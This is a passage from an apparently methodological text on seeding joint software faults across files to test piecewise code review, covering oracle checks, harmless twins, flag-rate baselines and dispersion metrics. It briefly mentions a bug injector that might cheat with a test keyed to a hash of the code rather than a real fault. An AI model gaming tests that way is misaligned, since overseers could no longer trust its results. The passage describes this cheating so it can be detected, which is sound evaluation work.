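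The researchers inspected a sample by hand, and 98.85 percent of it met their requirement that the bug have an adverse effect when the code runs. But a program that fails to start also meets that requirement, and in a seeded set the faulty program has to start and do most of its work correctly. Python has no separate compilation step to catch a broken import, so an experimenter working in Python should at least load every module before running the oracle test.

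### One oracle for the faulty version and one for the fixed

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, used a pair of oracles to validate 344 real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and two browser JavaScript engines. Each vulnerability came with an input that triggers it and a patch that fixes it. They ran the input several times on the faulty version and required at least one crash of the expected type. They then applied the patch, rebuilt the program with the same settings and ran the input several more times, requiring every run to end without a valid crash.

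The two requirements differ because some of these vulnerabilities depend on timing. A single crash shows that the fault exists, but a patched program could run cleanly once and still contain the fault.

The type of crash also matters, because an input can crash the program without triggering the intended fault. When Lee and colleagues asked AI agents to find inputs that trigger the vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 caused a crash in 58 of the 103 cases from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, but only 49 of these crashes came from the intended vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 caused a crash in 42 cases, 23 of them from the intended vulnerability. In one of GPT-5.5's failures, the fixed version crashed in the same way as the faulty one.

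The record of a seeded fault should therefore describe the expected failure, which in the email test is `sign_in()` returning `None`. If the test instead stops because the list of users doesn't exist, it has failed for the wrong reason.

A rule that requires a crash before the patch and a clean exit after it can also be too strict. It would have rejected 204 of the 464 successes that Lee and colleagues counted across all the agents, because the patched version still crashed from a related bug or ended with a harmless error. Someone who seeds faults can avoid most of these problems, because the "fixed" version is the sound code, which has already passed the first check.

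A seeded fault should also make its test fail on every run. Suppose a test fails at random 10 percent of the time, whatever code it runs on. If each version is run once, there is a 9 percent chance that the sound code passes and the faulty code fails. If the sound code must pass five runs and the faulty code must fail five, the chance falls to about six in a million.

Repeated runs can't make up for a badly written test, however, so someone also has to read the test. In an appendix on how a bug injector might cheat, Wei and colleagues describe a test that computes a random-looking number from the text of the code and passes only if the number is small enough. The test gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, but that result has nothing to do with any fault.

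### Restoring one file at a time

A fault that passes all five checks may still include edits that contribute nothing. SSR, the system that Wei and colleagues built to plant and repair bugs, looks for these with a procedure called inverse mutation testing:

1. Apply the whole bug and list the tests that now fail.
2. Restore one of the changed files to its original state, leaving the others faulty.
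3. Run the original tests again. If at least one test on the list now passes, the restored file contributed to the bug.
4. Return to the full bug and repeat with the next file.

SSR rejects the bug if any changed file doesn't contribute to it. This check reverses ordinary mutation testing by using the tests to assess the code changes. The email lockout passes because restoring either file lets Ann sign in. If the bug also changed a comment in a third file, restoring that file would make no difference, and SSR would reject the bug.

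The procedure can't tell a joint fault from two unrelated bugs. Consider the merged fault from the section on rules, which swaps two arguments in `login.py` and shortens sessions to 60 seconds in `settings.py`:

| File restored | Lockout test | Session test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails |
| `login.py` | Passes | Fails |
| `settings.py` | Fails | Passes |

When two independent bugs in different files are merged into one fault, restoring either file makes one failing test pass. The check counts both files as contributing because a different test can recover for each file, even though each bug would do the same harm without the other. This matters little for training a model to repair code, but it would put merged faults into a set meant to contain joint faults.

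Requiring every oracle test to recover each time would exclude this merger. But the procedure restores whole files, so it still couldn't detect a useless edit in the same file as a necessary one. With three or more files, it also never tests any one file's edits by themselves.

### A definition that covers every combination

A stricter definition considers every combination of edits. Let *F(S)* be 1 if an oracle test fails when only the edits in the set *S* have been applied to the sound code, and 0 if all the oracle tests pass. A set *P* of two or more edits is a joint fault if

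- *F(P)* = 1, and
- *F(S)* = 0 for every proper subset *S* of *P*, meaning every set that leaves out at least one of the edits.

The empty set, which represents the sound code, is one of these subsets. The merged fault fails the definition because *F* is 1 for the swapped arguments alone.

A set of *n* parts has 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets, counting the full set and the empty one, so the complete check takes that many runs. It is short enough to write out:

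```python
from itertools import combinations

def is_joint(parts, fails):
    for size in range(len(parts)):
        for subset in combinations(parts, size):
            if fails(subset):
                return False    # some of the parts are enough
    return fails(parts)
```

Here, `fails()` applies the given edits to a fresh copy of the code and runs the oracle tests. It should stop with an error if the result doesn't build, because a program that can't run has neither passed nor failed. If one edit adds a parameter to `find()` and another supplies it, the program may not work with only one of them, so the experimenter should treat such edits as a single part.

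In *FixReverter*, Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022) arrived at almost the same definition for a different purpose, comparing fuzzers. They undid protective checks in ten programs, mostly written in C, making nearly 8,000 edits. When an input crashed a program, they identified the edits responsible by rerunning the input with different subsets of the edits it had triggered. They started with single edits and skipped any set that contained a smaller set already known to cause the crash.

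They used "individual cause" for an edit that was enough by itself, and "combination cause" for a set of edits that all had to be present. Their procedure reports a combination cause only after running every smaller subset without a crash, so the result meets the definition above for that input. The five fuzzers in the study exposed 219 individual causes and 221 combination causes.

Many joint faults can therefore arise by accident, even though randomly paired mutants almost never produce them. One likely reason is that programs often check the same thing twice, as the website would if both `upload.py` and `storage.py` cleaned a picture's name. Removing protective checks may thus be a better source of candidates than flipping operators. However, the two checks may be in the same function, and an edit that is harmless with one input may cause a crash with another.

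*FixReverter* also gives each edit a switch, so one compiled program can run with any combination of edits. This saves time when builds are slow, as long as the experimenter removes the switches before anyone reviews the code.

*Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) applies a similar condition to the features of configurable software. Building on a definition by Garvin and Cohen, it counts an effect as a necessary interaction only if every minimal cause involves at least two features, so that no single feature is enough to cause the effect, as with the parts of a joint fault.

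### The email fault in four versions

The email lockout has two parts, so the complete check takes four runs. In each run, the test registers "ann@x.org" and then signs in as "Ann@x.org".

| Edits applied | Address that reaches `find()` | How `find()` compares | Oracle test | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ann@x.org | Ignores case | Passes | 0 |
| A' only | Ann@x.org | Ignores case | Passes | 0 |
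| B' only | ann@x.org | Exactly | Passes | 0 |
| A' and B' | Ann@x.org | Exactly | Fails | 1 |

The second and third rows are the harmless twins. The experimenter should run the project's whole test suite on each of them, not just the oracle test. If an existing test requires `normalise()` to return lower-case letters, it will fail under A' alone. It is better to choose a different fault than to delete that test, because somebody evidently wanted the behaviour and A' would still break it.

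The result also depends on the test data. The oracle test starts with an empty list of users and creates Ann's account through `sign_up()`. If the real site has some accounts stored with capital letters, from before `normalise()` existed, B' alone would lock those users out, even though *F* is 0 in the third row. A realistic copy of the database, with invented names, would expose this, as would a second test that adds such an account directly to the list.

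### When *n* + 1 runs are enough

Each extra part doubles the number of runs, but fewer runs are enough if adding a part never removes a failure. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, call this property monotonicity: if a set of parts causes the failure, so does every larger set that contains it.

With monotonicity, the experimenter needs to run only the full set and the *n* sets that each leave out one part. Every smaller set is contained in one of those *n* sets, and if the smaller set caused a failure, the larger one would fail too. If all *n* sets pass, every smaller set would also pass. Four parts therefore need five runs instead of 16, and ten parts need 11 instead of 1,024.

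The shortcut comes from delta debugging, a family of methods that reduce a failing program or a list of changes to a small part that still fails. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes a search through 8,721 changes to the debugger GDB for the one that caused a failure. The search took 470 tests and skipped any set of changes contained in a set already known to pass. Most arbitrary selections of the changes were unlikely to form a consistent program, which is another reason to choose parts that each leave the code working.

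Tao and Xue warn that monotonicity may not hold in practice. Without it, the *n* + 1 runs show only what they call 1-minimality: the failure disappears if any single element is removed. This is weaker than the definition of a joint fault, because one part may cause a failure alone but not when combined with some of the others.

### Masking

Masking occurs when one edit hides the effect of another. Suppose the website's profile page should show a user's latest login. `history.py` lists the logins with the newest first, `page.py` passes the list on, and `profile.py` shows the first entry. Three edits each reverse something:

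- `history.py` lists the oldest login first.
- `page.py` reverses the list before passing it on.
- `profile.py` shows the last entry instead of the first.

The oracle test signs Ann in twice and checks that the page shows the second login.

| Edits applied | Login shown | Oracle test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Second | Passes |
| Any one | First | Fails |
| Any two | Second | Passes |
| All three | First | Fails |

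The shortcut runs only the last two rows. The full set fails, and leaving out any one edit removes the failure, so the shortcut wrongly accepts the set as a joint fault with three parts. Each edit causes a failure alone, and adding any second edit cancels it. The complete check rejects the set the first time it runs a single edit alone.

When a fault has only two parts, masking can't make the shortcut give a wrong result in this way, because the only run it skips is the one on the sound code, which the experimenter has already tested. Masking can cause this error once there are three parts, but the complete check then takes only eight runs, so there is little reason to use the shortcut for the small faults in most seeded sets.

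Researchers who try to locate faults from test results know masking well. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey, cites experiments by Debroy and Wong in which faults interfered with each other in 67 percent of the programs they assessed. The figure also counts faults that helped reveal one another, so the share with masking could be lower. *FLIMs* (2025) describes the same problem with mutants, where a new error can cancel an existing one so the program's final output is correct.

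An unknown fault in the original project could hide a seeded one, and two seeded faults in the same copy of the code could hide each other. After seeding all the faults, the experimenter should therefore run every oracle test again on the exact copy that the reviewers will receive.

For larger faults, Wong and colleagues used variational execution, which treats each edit as an on-off option and follows all the combinations in a single run, sharing the work they have in common. For each test, it produces a logical formula that describes when the test fails. For the email fault, the formula would be "A' and B'". The formula for a joint fault must require every part to be present. The three reversals wouldn't meet this condition, because their formula would be "an odd number of edits". The technique doesn't scale to every program, but it suits a fault with many parts in a small program.

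### Faults that pass without crossing a boundary

A fault made by one edit trivially meets the two conditions on *F*. Its only proper subset is the empty set, so the experimenter only has to run the sound code and the faulty code. The 60-second session meets both conditions, as it should, because it is a real contract violation. But changing `==` to `!=` in `find()` also meets them, even though a reader can see that mistake by reading `find()` alone.

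Adding parts doesn't solve this. If one function checks for a null pointer twice, removing both checks creates a joint fault that lies entirely within that function.

A reviewer may be able to spot a joint fault from one file even when its parts are in different files. The flaw that LAVA planted across `encodings.c` and `readcdf.c` should pass all four runs, although the strange pointer arithmetic in `readcdf.c` reveals it. The runs test only how the program behaves, so what a reviewer can infer from one piece of the code needs a separate check ("Proving that no single piece gives the fault away").

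## Proving that no single piece gives the fault away

A single file can reveal a seeded fault, as `readcdf.c` does with LAVA's. To exclude such faults, the experimenter has to find out what a reviewer can tell from each piece of the code on its own. Faults copied from a published collection of vulnerabilities need the same check, because a label that marks a function as vulnerable doesn't show where the evidence is.

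### What a label of "vulnerable" leaves out

Risse and colleagues examined 300 functions, drawing 100 at random from those labelled vulnerable in each of three popular datasets (BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul). Two security researchers independently studied each function, the commit that patched it and any published report. They first decided whether the function really was the source of a vulnerability, with a limit of 15 minutes each. They agreed on 82 percent of the functions and settled the rest by discussion. The labelling took more than 150 hours.

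Only 151 of the 300 functions were the source of a vulnerability. Another 146 were not, and 71 of those had changed only because the real repair was elsewhere. For example, when a repaired function gains a parameter, all its callers have to supply it.

For the 151, the researchers then asked whether anyone could identify the vulnerability from the function alone. They agreed 98 percent of the time on this question, and their final answer was no in every case. Added up over the three datasets, this is what a reader would also need:

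| Missing information | Functions |
|---|---|
| The code of another function | 73 (48%) |
| The values that callers pass in | 64 (42%) |
| A macro or global variable | 9 (6%) |
| The declaration of a type | 3 (2%) |
| The environment in which the program runs | 2 (1%) |

They also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable, succeeding with 82. From both sets of results, they concluded that more than 90 percent of functions cannot be judged without context.

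Someone reading one function can still suspect some of these vulnerabilities, so that finding doesn't mean that more than 90 percent of them are hidden from such a reader. One of the paper's examples, from TensorFlow Lite, divides by an argument called `num_splits`, and the program crashes if the argument is zero. Nobody can tell from this function whether its callers rule out zero, but a careful reader would notice the division and ask. A seeded fault meant to test piecewise review has to be hard to suspect from one piece, which is a stricter requirement than being impossible to confirm from one.

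Risse and colleagues studied single functions, mostly in C, and suggest that the problem may be much smaller for whole files or modules. If an experimenter gives each reviewer a file, a fault from these datasets may not cross the boundary between files.

### Asking judges whether one piece is enough

The most direct check is to ask a judge, human or model, whether a piece contains enough information to reveal the fault. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 this about 138 vulnerable functions, giving it each function and a summary of its confirmed defect. The model judged that 99 of them (71.7 percent) required outside evidence. That evidence was in the code of a called function in 60 percent of those cases, in callers' checks in 19 percent, in type definitions and global constants in 13 percent, and in earlier steps in the data's path in 8 percent.

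One of these functions, from the communications library PJSIP, reads the character at a scanner's current position and advances to the next one. This is safe as long as the position is inside the buffer, but the buffer's limits are in a type definition, and a caller can move the position past the end.

The human judges found that every function needed context, while the model classified 28 percent as not needing it. The samples were different, and the standards probably were too. The human judges counted a vulnerability as dependent on context if other code could have prevented it, which is true of almost any function. The model was told what the defect was before it read the function, which may have made some defects seem more obvious than they were. The human judges had read the patch, so they had hindsight too.

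Human judgment has better support here, because two people worked independently and published their reasons. Li and colleagues describe no human check of the model's 138 answers. But human review is slow, and took about half an hour of work per function in the study by Risse and colleagues. For a seeded set of fifty faults, it makes sense to have a model discard the obvious failures and two people read the rest.

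The wording of the question matters more than who answers it. If asked whether `readcdf.c` alone proves that LAVA's flaw is harmful, a strict judge would say no, since the file doesn't show what `lava_get()` returns. The flaw would then pass the test, although any reader would object to it. A better test gives judges the piece without mentioning a fault and asks what problems they see. A second question can then test whether they know what they are missing. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) has a prompt that asks whether the context is sufficient and, if it isn't, which functions the reader needs. For the edited `normalise()`, a good answer would name `find()`.

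Even if the question is well worded, the answers are only the opinions of a few judges, and another reviewer might still spot the fault from one file.

### Withholding context and restoring it

An experimenter can measure how many faults reviewers find with only the piece and how many they find with the surrounding code as well, rather than asking for opinions. If reviewers find more faults with the extra code, that code presumably contained something they needed.

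Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, built a collection called JitVul for such comparisons. It contains 879 vulnerable functions, each paired with its repaired version. A model had to classify both, and the researchers counted a pair as correct only if it got both right. They varied how much of the surrounding code the model could see. These are GPT-4o's results with the basic prompt:

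| What GPT-4o could see | F1 | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| The function only | 65.96 | 1.02% |
| The function, with callers and callees chosen by textual similarity | 63.30 | 1.03% |
| The function, with tools to look up callers and callees | 57.77 | 17.63% |

F1 and pair accuracy rank the three settings in opposite orders. Half the functions are vulnerable, so a model that calls everything vulnerable has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 50 percent, which gives an F1 of 66.7. GPT-4o came close to that score with the function alone by giving the same answer to nearly every pair. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25 percent of pairs right, more than any setting in the table.

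Much of the gain to 17.63 percent is possible without added context. When Yildiz and colleagues told GPT-4o to work step by step, it got 15.02 percent of pairs right from the function alone and 19.13 percent with the tools, which reduced the tools' advantage from 16.6 points to 4.1. The researchers also don't know how many of the 879 vulnerabilities involve more than one function, so even a perfect reviewer might show only a small gain from context.

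Models newer than GPT-4o have the same difficulty when they see only the function. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 flagged 93.8 percent of vulnerable functions but got only 15.2 percent of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 27.3 percent right.

Such over-reporting can't be detected without sound code for comparison. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, tested four models on vulnerabilities that they classed as interprocedural. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 97.6 percent of them when given only the function and 97.9 percent when also given the called functions. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent, and these rates don't show that the faults were visible from the function alone.

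In code review, too, a model can find some issues without the context that engineers thought necessary. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,505 review comments on 200 proposed changes. Experienced engineers checked each comment and judged that 754 needed only the changed lines, 518 needed the whole file, and 233 needed information from across the repository. Without extra context, GPT-5.2 found 50.7 percent of the issues in the first group and 42.9 percent of those in the third. Adding code found by either of two search methods slightly lowered the result for the third group, to 40.3 or 41.6 percent.

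GPT-5.2 may have done so well without the repository for several reasons. The models always received the title and description of the change, which Zhang and colleagues counted as part of the repository's context. GPT-5.2 was also one of six models whose reviews had supplied most of the 1,505 comments, so the list favoured issues that such models tend to raise. And it made 2.35 comments per patch, of which only 7 percent matched a listed issue, so some matches may have been lucky guesses. Whatever the reason, GPT-5.2 reported some issues without the repository even though they were labelled as needing it.

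Restoring context can make detection worse. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li and colleagues added callers, called functions and global variables to the input of two small trained models on three datasets. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 350 proposed changes. When the models received file contents as well as the change, they detected far fewer of the issues that depend on context. The likely explanation is that useful lines are harder to find in a longer text.

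Stronger reviewers may show no gap for a different reason. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) compared a minimal prompt with a more detailed one that included a map of which functions call which. Severity-weighted security findings rose by 86 percent for a small model, Gemma-4-31B, but by only 2 percent for GPT-5.5. The prompt changed along with the context, so the increase can't be attributed to the map alone. Still, the same code can produce a large gap with one reviewer and almost none with another.

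Experimenters using this method should therefore add a control in which reviewers of file A also receive an irrelevant file of the same length as file B. If file B helps reviewers more than the irrelevant file does, the benefit comes from file B's contents. But a lack of benefit wouldn't show that file A alone reveals the fault.

### Why harmless twins are stronger

A harmless twin settles part of the question by logic. Suppose a reviewer sees only file A, which contains edit A'. In the faulty version of the website, file B contains edit B'. In the twin it doesn't, and the program works correctly. The reviewer's copy of file A is identical in both cases. If *p* is the probability that the reviewer flags it, then

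*P*(flag | faulty version) = *P*(flag | twin) = *p*.

The left side is the hit rate, the share of faulty versions that the reviewer flags. The middle is the false-alarm rate on the twin. The two are equal because the reviewer can't know which version they are reading. A careful reviewer may have a different *p* from a careless one, but neither can tell the versions apart. The same argument applies to a reviewer of file B, using the twin that contains only B'.

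This holds for every possible reviewer, including models that don't exist yet, whereas the other two tests provide evidence only about the people and models that took part. It also removes a weakness of JitVul's pairs, in which the two versions of the function have different text. A reviewer might classify both correctly by recognising a familiar repair, without understanding any other function. With a twin, the visible text offers no such clue.

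The argument holds only if the twin is harmless, which the four runs in the previous section check. Everything else the reviewer receives, such as test results, commit messages and file order, must also be the same for both versions. No reviewer should work on both versions, because they might remember the first.

File A's text is the same in both versions, so one set of reviews can serve for both. Collecting a separate set for each version checks the procedure, because a large difference in flag rates would suggest that some clue leaked. With 50 reviews of each version and a flag rate of 30 percent, the difference has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a gap of 10 or 15 points could easily be chance.

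The experimenter should also compare *p* with the flag rate for the original file and reject parts that reviewers flag much more often, because equal rates alone don't make a good fault. Reviewers of `readcdf.c` might flag LAVA's pointer arithmetic 90 percent of the time, whether or not `encodings.c` stores the number that triggers the fault. Piecewise review would then still appear to catch nearly every fault. The elevator's overload check, which tests whether the weight equals the maximum, has the same problem.

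The same idea works for faults made by one edit, although they have no separate parts. For the 60-second session, the experimenter can write a sound version in which `login.py` expects minutes:

```python
SESSION_LENGTH = 60                            # settings.py, as in the faulty version
expires = time.time() + SESSION_LENGTH * 60    # login.py, changed to expect minutes
```

The planted `settings.py` is now part of a working program, and the original `login.py`, which expects seconds, was already part of the sound code. So no one can tell from either file alone whether the program is faulty. For the picture upload, a sound version could likewise clean the name in `storage.py` instead of `upload.py`.

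Trying to write such a version can show that a fault is local. For example, if `find()` returns users whose address does *not* match, no sensible change to another file makes that correct. The companion code has to be plausible, though, and a reviewer would be right to object to code that makes sense only in a program nobody would write. Risse and colleagues invented a harmful setting for 82 of 90 supposedly secure functions, so with enough ingenuity one could probably also invent a harmless setting for many bad edits.

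### Why two reviewers raise more flags

A pair of reviewers will flag the faulty version more often than the twin, even though neither reviewer can tell the two versions apart. Suppose two reviewers work independently, one seeing file A and the other file B. Each flags an edited file 30 percent of the time and an untouched file 5 percent of the time.

| Version | Flag on file A | Flag on file B | At least one flag |
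|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 5% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% |
| Twin with A' only | 30% | 5% | 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 33.5% |
| Faulty, with A' and B' | 30% | 30% | 1 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 51% |

The faulty version has two slightly odd files, which gives reviewers two chances to object, but neither reviewer connected the files. An experimenter who compares only the faulty and clean versions would still conclude that piecewise review detects 51 percent of faults with few false alarms. Even the comparison with the twin shows a rise of 17.5 points. With three parts, the 51 percent would become 65.7 percent.

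Untouched files make the count even less informative. If the website had 20 files, each with its own reviewer, at least one reviewer would raise a flag in 64 percent of clean versions and 81 percent of faulty ones. At a minimum, the experimenter should count only flags on the edited files.

There are two ways to avoid giving credit for such flags. One is to require reviewers to name the interaction: what each file does and what goes wrong when they combine. The other is to compare detection with the rate that separate flags would produce, which is 51 percent here. That baseline can be calculated from the sound versions. If *c* is the share of clean versions with at least one flag, and *t<sub>A</sub>* and *t<sub>B</sub>* are the shares for the two twins, then

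baseline = 1 − (1 − *t<sub>A</sub>*)(1 − *t<sub>B</sub>*) / (1 − *c*).

With the figures above, this is 1 − 0.665 × 0.665 / 0.9025, or 51 percent. Dividing by 1 − *c* is necessary because each twin also contains one untouched file, whose flags would otherwise count in the baseline.

The formula is also useful for reviewers who see the whole codebase, because they too can object to odd lines without connecting them. Suppose they flag 5 percent of clean versions, 20 percent of each twin and 60 percent of faulty versions. Their baseline is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.95, or about 33 percent. The other 27 points are evidence that they used both files. The 51 percent flagged under piecewise review involved no understanding of the fault, so comparing it directly with the 60 percent under whole review would wrongly suggest that dividing the code only lowers the flag rate by 9 points.

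The baseline should be calculated for each fault and then averaged. Suppose half the faults have two conspicuous edits, each flagged 60 percent of the time, and nobody flags any edits in the other half. Separate flags would catch 84 percent of the first half and none of the second, or 42 percent overall. Calculating the baseline from the average flag rate of 30 percent would instead give 51 percent, which would hide some real cross-file reasoning.

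Naming the interaction is the better main measure, because the baseline assumes that flagging one piece doesn't affect the chance of flagging another. That is reasonable for two people working separately but less so for one person reading both files, who may become more suspicious after finding something odd. The baseline is still worth reporting when reviewers only mark lines and give no reasons.

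### When a reviewer rightly questions an assumption

A careful reviewer of file A might write: "This keeps capital letters. If any lookup compares addresses exactly, people will be locked out." The reviewer can't know whether such a lookup exists, but the warning is true and useful. It seems unfair to count it as a false alarm in the twin, and too generous to count it as a detection in the faulty version.

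Such warnings can be accurate. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes CREED, a prompt that has a language model read one function, infer what its developer assumed, and work out when those assumptions would fail. On 50 recent vulnerabilities, CREED explained the known flaw in 39. In one of them, a function checks a payment's site but not its owner before cancelling the payment.

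This is compatible with Risse and colleagues' findings, because they asked whether a reader could establish that a function makes the program vulnerable, while CREED reports how it could. CREED's mistakes show the difference. Liu and Böhme inspected the first warning for each of the 50 functions and judged 13 to be false alarms. In ten of those, CREED had reported a correct condition, but a caller or a called function already guarded against it, which makes those ten functions close to natural harmless twins.

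The number of warnings matters too, because a reviewer who lists every assumption in a file will probably include the one that the experimenter broke. CREED produced 310 warnings for its 39 successes, or about eight for each known flaw it explained. The first warning alone matched the known flaw in only 23 of the 50 functions.

The fairest solution is to record conditional warnings in a category of their own. For the email lockout, remarks from the reviewer of file A would score as follows:

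| Remark | Faulty version | Twin with A' only |
|---|---|---|
| "Removing `lower()` looks like a mistake." | No credit | False alarm |
| "This locks people out if a lookup compares exactly. Check `find()`." | Conditional warning | Conditional warning |
| "`find()` compares exactly, so Ann can't log in." | Detection | False alarm |

A reviewer who has only file A might still guess that `find()` compares exactly and be credited with detecting the fault in the faulty version. Reviewers of the same file would make that guess equally often in the twin, so subtracting the twin's rate of such guesses removes the advantage.

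The value of a conditional warning depends on whether the review process follows it up. If nobody does, Ann stays locked out. If the process sends the question to the reviewer of file B, that person can look at `find()` and confirm the fault, which means the divided review has found it. The experimenter should then run the same follow-up on the twin, where it should find no fault, and report how many questions people had to check for each fault found.

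If most reviewers give the same warning about a part, the experimenter should replace that part, even if every warning is correct, because it makes the dependency too obvious.

Graders also need a definition of a complete explanation. Lira and colleagues gave 2 points for the correct vulnerability type, location and root cause, 1 point if the location was wrong or the cause incomplete, and 0 for a wrong type or a fundamentally incorrect explanation. For a cross-boundary fault, full marks should require describing the relevant behaviour on both sides of the boundary. Otherwise a reviewer could earn full marks by describing `normalise()` correctly without mentioning `find()`.

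A language model can do much of this grading. In the study by Liu and Böhme, GPT-5.4 compared explanations with the known facts about each vulnerability and agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 explanations. In the other two cases, it rejected a correct explanation. This is easier than deciding whether one file is enough, because the grader is given the answer. The grader should first classify each remark as an objection, a condition or a claim about both files, without knowing which version the reviewer saw. The experimenter can then apply the table, so that a vague complaint isn't counted as a detection just because the fault is known.

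## Controlling how far apart the parts of a fault lie

The two files that cause the email lockout could be in the same folder or far apart in a large repository. The oracle test gives the same four results either way, but a reviewer who has the whole codebase may be less likely to connect the files if they are far apart. The distance between the parts of a fault, measured in files, packages or calls, is its dispersion. If dispersion varies from fault to fault, an experimenter can't tell whether reviewers missed a fault because of its kind or because of its dispersion.

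In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood found that many of the defects people struggled to find in a code inspection experiment were "delocalised", meaning that a reader had to gather information from different parts of the software to recognise them. This is a reason to seed such faults, but it doesn't show whether a fault spread across ten folders is harder to find than one spread across two.

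### Files, folders and calls

The simplest measure is the number of files someone must read to see the harm. That number is two for both the email lockout and the 60-second session. The session fault's only edit is in `settings.py`, so counting edited files would miss half of the fault. A file count is easy to explain and check, but it is the same whether the files are neighbouring or distant.

Folder distance separates those cases. Suppose `normalise()` is in the folder `src/site/accounts/forms/email` and `find()` is in `src/site/storage/users/lookup`. Each path has five folders, and the first two are the same. The distance is 1 minus the number of leading folders the paths share divided by the length of the longer path, or 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If the paths shared the first four folders, it would be 0.2. The measure's usefulness depends on how well the folders reflect the code's structure, and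 the distance is always zero in a project that keeps every file in one folder.

Call-graph distance is the number of calls on the shortest route between two functions. In the lockout example, `may_try()` calls `locked_out()`, so their distance is 1. `normalise()` and `find()` never call each other, but `sign_in()` calls both, so their distance is 2 if the route can follow calls in either direction. For the child who ends up in Ann's account, the shortest route may be long and irrelevant, because the two features are connected through a stored address, not a call. `SESSION_LENGTH` isn't a function, so an ordinary call graph doesn't contain it. An experimenter who uses this measure should add shared variables, settings and stored data to the graph.

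These measures often differ, since a function can call another many folders away. Recording all three for every fault is worthwhile because doing so takes little effort and nobody knows in advance which one matters to a given reviewer.

### Degree of scattering

Eaddy, Zimmermann and colleagues (2008), in *Do Crosscutting Concerns Cause Defects?*, used a more elaborate measure. They wanted to know how widely a program spreads the code for one "concern", such as a single requirement. Let *T* be the number of classes in the program and *c<sub>t</sub>* the share of the concern's lines that are in class *t*. The degree of scattering is

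DOS = 1 − *T* · Σ(*c<sub>t</sub>* − 1/*T*)² / (*T* − 1).

DOS is 0 if all the concern's lines are in one class and 1 if every class has an equal share. In the study's example of a program with four classes, DOS is 1 if each class holds 25 percent of the concern's code, and 0.08 if one class holds 97 percent and the others 1 percent each. A plain count of classes is 4 in both cases.

The degree of scattering is easier to apply to a seeded fault when the formula is written as *T*/(*T* − 1) · (1 − Σ*c<sub>t</sub>*²) and uses files instead of classes. On a website with 40 files, two one-line edits in different files score 40/39 × 0.5, or about 0.51, whichever two files they are in. If one of the edits grows to nine lines, the score drops to 0.18, although both edits are still in the same files. The degree of scattering measures how evenly the lines are divided among files, which is useful to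 know about a requirement but has little to do with how far apart two edits are.

The score also depends on *T*. Eaddy and colleagues warn against comparing scores between programs, or between versions of one program, that have different sets of classes. Moving a function into a new file would therefore change the scale of the score as well as the distance between the parts of the fault.

They studied three Java programs, comparing how widely each concern's code was scattered against the number of bugs developers had fixed in it. The two were correlated in all three, with coefficients from 0.29 to over 0.7. In Rhino, a JavaScript engine, the rules for looking up a name involved 68 classes and 73 bugs, more than any other requirement.

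Eaddy and colleagues expected DOS to predict bugs better than simple counts of classes or methods, but mostly the counts did better. In Mylyn-Bugzilla, for example, the counts correlated with the number of bugs at 0.57 and 0.61, and the two versions of DOS at 0.39 and 0.50. The number of lines was the strongest or second strongest predictor in every program. In Mylyn-Bugzilla it alone accounted for 73 percent of the variation, and scattering added little. But in Rhino the best model used only scattering measures.

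This evidence is about how many mistakes programmers make, and reviewers may have different difficulties. But it suggests that file count is a reasonable starting point, and that any comparison of near and far faults has to hold size constant.

### Hunk divergence

Nashid, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches*, proposed a measure for bug fixes that change several places. A hunk is a block of consecutive edits. For two hunks, the divergence is

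*D*<sub>lex</sub> · (*D*<sub>ast</sub> + γ · *D*<sub>file</sub>) / (1 + γ).

- *D*<sub>lex</sub>, the lexical distance, is 1 minus the BLEU score, which measures how many short sequences of words or symbols two texts have in common.
- *D*<sub>ast</sub>, the structural distance, depends on how far apart the hunks are in the file's syntax tree. It is 1 if they are in different files.
- *D*<sub>file</sub> is the folder distance described above.
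- γ is a weight, set to 2, that makes the folder distance count for more.

For a whole fix with *n* hunks, the divergence is the average over all pairs, multiplied by ln *n*.

For example, two edits in different files with a lexical distance of 0.9 and a folder distance of 0.6 have a divergence of 0.9 × (1 + 2 × 0.6) / 3 = 0.66. Multiplying this by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives 0.46 for the fix.

The trouble with using this score to control distance is that the lexical distance multiplies everything else. Here is the same calculation for four pairs of edits, all in different files:

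| Pair of edits | Lexical distance | Folder distance | Divergence of the pair | Times ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different wording, far apart | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Different wording, closer together | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| More similar wording, far apart | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Identical wording, far apart | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Rewording an edit can change the divergence score as much as moving it to another part of the repository. Two identical edits score zero however far apart they are. This is a problem for joint faults made by removing the same check from two places. For example, deleting identical calls to `os.path.basename()` from `upload.py` and `storage.py` gives a score near zero even if the files are in unrelated packages.

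Nashid and colleagues had a good reason for this design, since they were measuring how hard it is to write a fix, and repeating one edit in five places is easier than writing five different edits. A reviewer has to connect the places, which is still difficult when the wording is identical.

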